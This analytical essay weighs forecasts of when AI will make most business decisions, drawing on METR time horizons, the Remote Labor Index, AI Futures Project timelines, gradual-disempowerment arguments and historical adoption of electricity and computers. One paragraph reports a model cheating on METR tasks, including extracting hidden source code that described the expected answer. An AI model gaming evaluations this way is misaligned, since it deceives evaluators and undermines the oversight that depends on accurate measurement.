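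A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold rise each year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hasn't slowed yet.

If the horizon is now 40 hours, it would have to double between five and six times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would happen in mid-2028 at the current pace, or in early 2030 at the older pace.

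#### Half the time is not good enough

An insurer wouldn't let AI settle claims without review if it got half of them wrong. To see how much a stricter standard matters, suppose that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour's worth of work. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have these horizons at other success rates:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
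| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

If the 99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 35 minutes to 40 hours in about 22 months. Requiring much better reliability would then add only about two years to the forecast.

The bigger problem is that the trend mostly describes tasks whose answers software can check. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many business decisions are closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, because nobody knows for months whether the decision was right.

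Ordinary office work is also harder for AI than one might expect from the horizon. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. METR's (2026) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Cheating matters for the delay too, since a manager has good reason to keep checking the work of an agent that sometimes games its targets.

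### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as video animation, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

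The best score, measured as odds, rose 27-fold in 13 months. The odds that AI assists an hour of American work rose by only about 31% in the 21 months to August 2026. This gap is some of the clearest evidence that AI's capability and use can increase at very different rates.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. The projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, so they leave out much of what a freelancer does, such as working out what a vague client wants. A client who used only AI would also get unacceptable work on more than half of the projects and have to check every one. That keeps AI at the second level of authority, though the client may need far fewer freelancers.

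### AI researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much more capable AI very soon. In November 2026, all the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI, even if it could otherwise hire the best people in the world. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The expert panel's median date for a somewhat weaker milestone was 2050.

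Their main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what one gets by applying the 80% to the doubling in proportional terms:

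2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

At that speed, a year's progress takes about seven months. The same calculation makes progress 1.2 times as fast at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 times as fast at the top, so a year's progress could take between five and ten months.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when this would lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
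| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Simulate how automation feeds back into progress | February 2027 |

For the simulation, they ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Before METR's report, the chance of a speedup that large was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. The February date therefore comes from runs that were unlikely under the model, and some of them may be unusual in ways that also make the next step too fast.

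#### How much to trust it

The methods are less independent than the table suggests because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The group has also revised its dates often. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported serious weaknesses in the group's use of METR's time horizon. It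 was unclear how long a horizon, if any, would be enough for an AI to replace an engineer. Frequent revisions are a reasonable response to new evidence, but they are also a reason not to put too much weight on the latest forecast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers test most ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but a company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait.

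Even if the 2027 date is right, it applies to an employer with an unusually short delay. The forecast does not show when a hospital or insurer would make the same choice.

### Why decisions may pass to AI even if nobody wants them to

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which people who don't rely on AI to make decisions can't compete with those who do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Applied to firms, it has four premises:

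1. AI becomes able to make some kind of decision about as well as people, and faster or more cheaply.
2. A firm that lets AI decide does better than a firm where a person approves every decision.
3. Firms that fall behind lose customers and money, so they copy the leaders or close.
4. No law or agreement holds everyone back.

If all four are true, AI will make most decisions of that kind, even if every manager would prefer to keep control. Competition would make firms dependent on AI, and that dependence would raise AI's share of decisions.

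The second premise depends heavily on what mistakes cost. Suppose two freight brokers each get 100 requests a day for a price on a lorry, and earn €50 from each job they win. The first checks every quote that her AI prepares. By the time she replies, many customers have booked elsewhere, so she wins 40 jobs and earns €2,000. The second lets AI send its quotes immediately and wins 60 jobs, worth €3,000. If 2% of those jobs involve a mistake that costs €200, she loses €240 and earns €2,760. But if each mistake costs €2,000, she loses €2,400 and earns €600. Checking every quote is more profitable once a mistake costs more than about €830.

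All four premises hold well enough in share trading. A firm that asked a person to approve each order would be far too slow, and the rules don't require it to. For most office work, the second premise is still unproven. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents barely raised the output of finished software, so a rival that held back from using them would have lost little.

The third premise is weakest where competition is weak. A tax office doesn't close because another country's is faster, and a patient in an ambulance doesn't compare hospitals. The fourth premise is already partly false, because European and American laws limit some automated decisions. A rule that applies to everyone removes much of the competitive pressure, because no freight broker loses work by checking quotes if all of them have to. Such a rule is harder to enforce against a broker in another country.

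Kulveit and colleagues worry that the fourth premise could become truer over time. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of those roles, people lose some of the influence they would need to pass a law to slow AI down.

#### Cotra's dates

Cotra expects that by the early 2030s AI will be better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely on a computer. The estimate comes from an interview recorded on 20 October 2025, before METR's report on Anthropic, and summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026). Cotra also thinks superintelligence that people can't control may arrive only about 12 months after AI automates AI research.

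The early 2030s forecast is for when AI becomes capable. If adoption took another three years, AI would be making most decisions of many kinds by the mid-2030s. But Cotra told 80,000 Hours that weaker AI would probably have spread widely before then, which could shorten the remaining delay.

### The case for a delay of decades

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI could eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades. After a model improves, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, and then firms have to learn to use it and reorganise around it.

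They give particular weight to safety. Where mistakes can ruin lives, organisations adopt new methods slowly, and laws often require them to. Software that predicts outcomes such as whether someone will commit another crime still mostly uses decades-old statistical methods, although newer ones have been available for years.

In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that an AI system often has to learn about unusual cases by doing real tasks in organisations. An AI travel agent has to book real flights to discover what goes wrong, and few customers want to risk being stranded by its mistakes. AI research tools have spread faster than shopping agents partly because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

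The two sides give different dates but partly agree on the outcome. Cotra described a world in which "humans are CEOs on paper" and have to let AI make the decisions because every other company does. Narayanan replied that we are "definitely headed for that world", and compared a company without AI to one that refuses to use the internet. He doubted that this was a safety risk and expected it to happen gradually over decades.

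Narayanan also questions what it would mean for AI to be good at running a company. A company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and AI that they can all buy gives none of them an edge. People would then concentrate on whatever AI still couldn't do. This is a good reason to expect human work to change rather than disappear, but AI could still make most of the decisions that used to set companies apart. For example, supermarkets could all use the same software to set prices, and compete instead on how friendly their staff are.

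### Electricity, computers and the internet

Earlier technologies give some idea of how long the delay might be. The electricity figures come from Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the computer figures from Autor, Katz and Krueger's *Computing Inequality* (1998), and the internet figures from Pew surveys.

| Technology | What it measures | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
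| Electricity (first power stations in 1882) | Share of American factory power from electric motors | Under 5% in 1899 | About half around 1920 |
| Personal computers (IBM PC in 1981) | Share of American workers using a computer at work | 25% in 1984 | About half in 1997 |
| Internet (fully open to business in 1995) | Share of American adults online | 14% in 1995 | About half in 2000 |
| Generative AI (ChatGPT in 2022) | Share of American workers using it for their jobs | 31% in late 2024 | 40.5% in August 2026 |
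| Generative AI | Share of American working hours it assists | 4.1% in late 2024 | 5.3% in August 2026 |

AI has clearly spread faster among workers than personal computers did. This is partly because people already owned the phones and computers they needed to try it, and many products were free, whereas a factory owner in 1890 could not try electricity so easily.

The factory power row is more comparable to assisted hours, since both measure how much of the work a technology does. AI also reached 5% much sooner here, taking less than four years to reach that share of working hours, while electric motors took about 17 years to reach it in factory power.

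After its slow start, electricity took another 20 years to go from 5% of factory power to half. Steam-powered factories had been built around one large engine, which turned a long shaft that drove every machine. At first, many owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work, which often meant a new building.

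Most firms that use AI are probably where factories were when they had only replaced the steam engine. Their staff use a chatbot for existing tasks, and few companies have rearranged the work. By this comparison, a 15-year delay would be normal. A three-year delay is still possible, because an insurer can change how it handles claims without a new building, and because AI can help design the new arrangement, which none of the older technologies could.

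### An economic model of 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combine capability and adoption in a single model of the American economy. The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into many separate instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI may be capable of reviewing all contracts, but firms use it for only some of them. So:

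Share of tasks done with AI = share AI can affect × share of those for which people use it

In mid-2026, by their estimate, AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. They then assume three different paths to the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Of those, share done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
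| **All tasks done with AI** | **4%** | **12%** | **30%** |
| Of those, share AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **All tasks AI does without a worker** | **2%** | **9%** | **27%** |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The rows down to the productivity gain are assumptions or follow directly from them, and the last three are the model's results. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, a major reason it stops at 2030.

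Office, sales, professional and management jobs make up about 62% of American employment, and the model assumes that AI affects only tasks in these jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI would do about 43% of that work without a worker (27 ÷ 62.4), compared with 14% in the substantial scenario and 3% in the modest one. Even 43% is less than half, although it could include most decisions of many particular kinds.

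#### What makes the extreme scenario so fast

Hulten's theorem gives a rough figure for the rise in productivity across the economy. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income is 60%, AI is used for 30% of tasks, and the gain on each is 0.80 (the model measures gains in logarithms, so 123% becomes 0.80):

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

GDP rises by more than twice as much, mainly because firms respond by investing in more computers and other equipment. The gain in GDP is 32%, but it would be 21% if that investment were much harder to expand, and 43% if firms could invest as much as they wanted without pushing up the cost.

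Capability, adoption and the gain per task matter about equally, because the model multiplies them. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20% of the tasks it can affect, as in the modest scenario, they would use it for 10% of all tasks. This delay in adoption would reduce the rise in productivity from about 14% to about 5%.

Adoption would also have to speed up a lot to match the fastest scenario. For the share of tasks to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, its log-odds would have to rise by about 0.97 a year, compared with 0.65 in the substantial scenario and 0.31 in the modest one. The log-odds of assisted hours have been rising by only 0.15 to 0.30 a year, so recent growth is closest to the modest scenario, or slower.

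The match is rough because tasks and hours are different measures. The model counts only tasks with significant AI use and gives assistance half weight, which helps explain why its starting figure of 1.4% is far below the 5.3% of hours that AI assists. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed, while others thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

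The model can't be used to determine whether self-improving AI will cause a sudden acceleration, because Korinek and colleagues include the effects of self-improvement in their assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how much it speeds up each task. The research part of the model adds very little, because physical work such as running laboratories still limits how fast new ideas arrive. They say the model probably underestimates this contribution, and several reviewers agreed.

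Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak effects today are compatible with any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### The facts behind the different dates

Part of the disagreement is about which period of history to learn from. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point to the past 150 years, when electricity, cars and computers arrived and growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. People who expect fast change look further back, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and conclude that 2% is not a limit. The first group also cites many failed predictions of a revolution, and the second cites many supposed bottlenecks that only slowed things down a little.

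One disagreement that is easier to test is whether skills AI learns from code, games and simulations carry over to work that is messy and hard to check. Narayanan says convincing evidence that they do would count against his view that the outside world limits AI's speed. METR's results on judgement tasks suggest the transfer is still incomplete, while the jump in the Remote Labor Index suggests it is improving fast.

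#### Can AI do the reorganising?

The length of the delay may depend most on whether AI can do the work of adopting AI. Suppose an insurer needs 36 months to let AI settle small claims: 12 to study the current process and design a new one, 12 to connect the software to its old systems, and 12 to retrain staff, negotiate with unions and satisfy the regulator. If AI does the first two parts ten times faster but can't help with the third, the total falls to 14.4 months (1.2 + 1.2 + 12), and speeding up the first two parts further couldn't bring it below 12.

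People who expect a short delay think AI will shrink the third part too, for example by training staff individually or preparing evidence for regulators, while those who expect a long delay think the third part accounts for most of it. The interviews with Anthropic's customers partly support the second view, since workers who feared for their jobs resisted changes that the software could already make.

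New companies could avoid much of this problem. An insurer that starts in 2028 with AI settling its claims has no old process to redesign and nobody to retrain. If it is cheaper, it can take customers from older insurers that haven't changed. It would still need a licence, capital and customers' trust. The AI-run shop in San Francisco was losing money even though it had no old processes to redesign.

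#### Would outsiders see it coming?

Cotra worries that AI companies will use their best systems mainly to build better AI, so most of the effects will reach everyone else late and all at once. Narayanan expects the rest of the world to adopt AI gradually, whatever happens inside those companies.

Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies began to trust AI across very broad areas, with AI working at the level of a team leader, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Part of that description may be coming true, since Anthropic's agents already write more than its staff can read. The part about money is much less certain, because Claude couldn't buy anything for Anthropic's office shop without asking a person.
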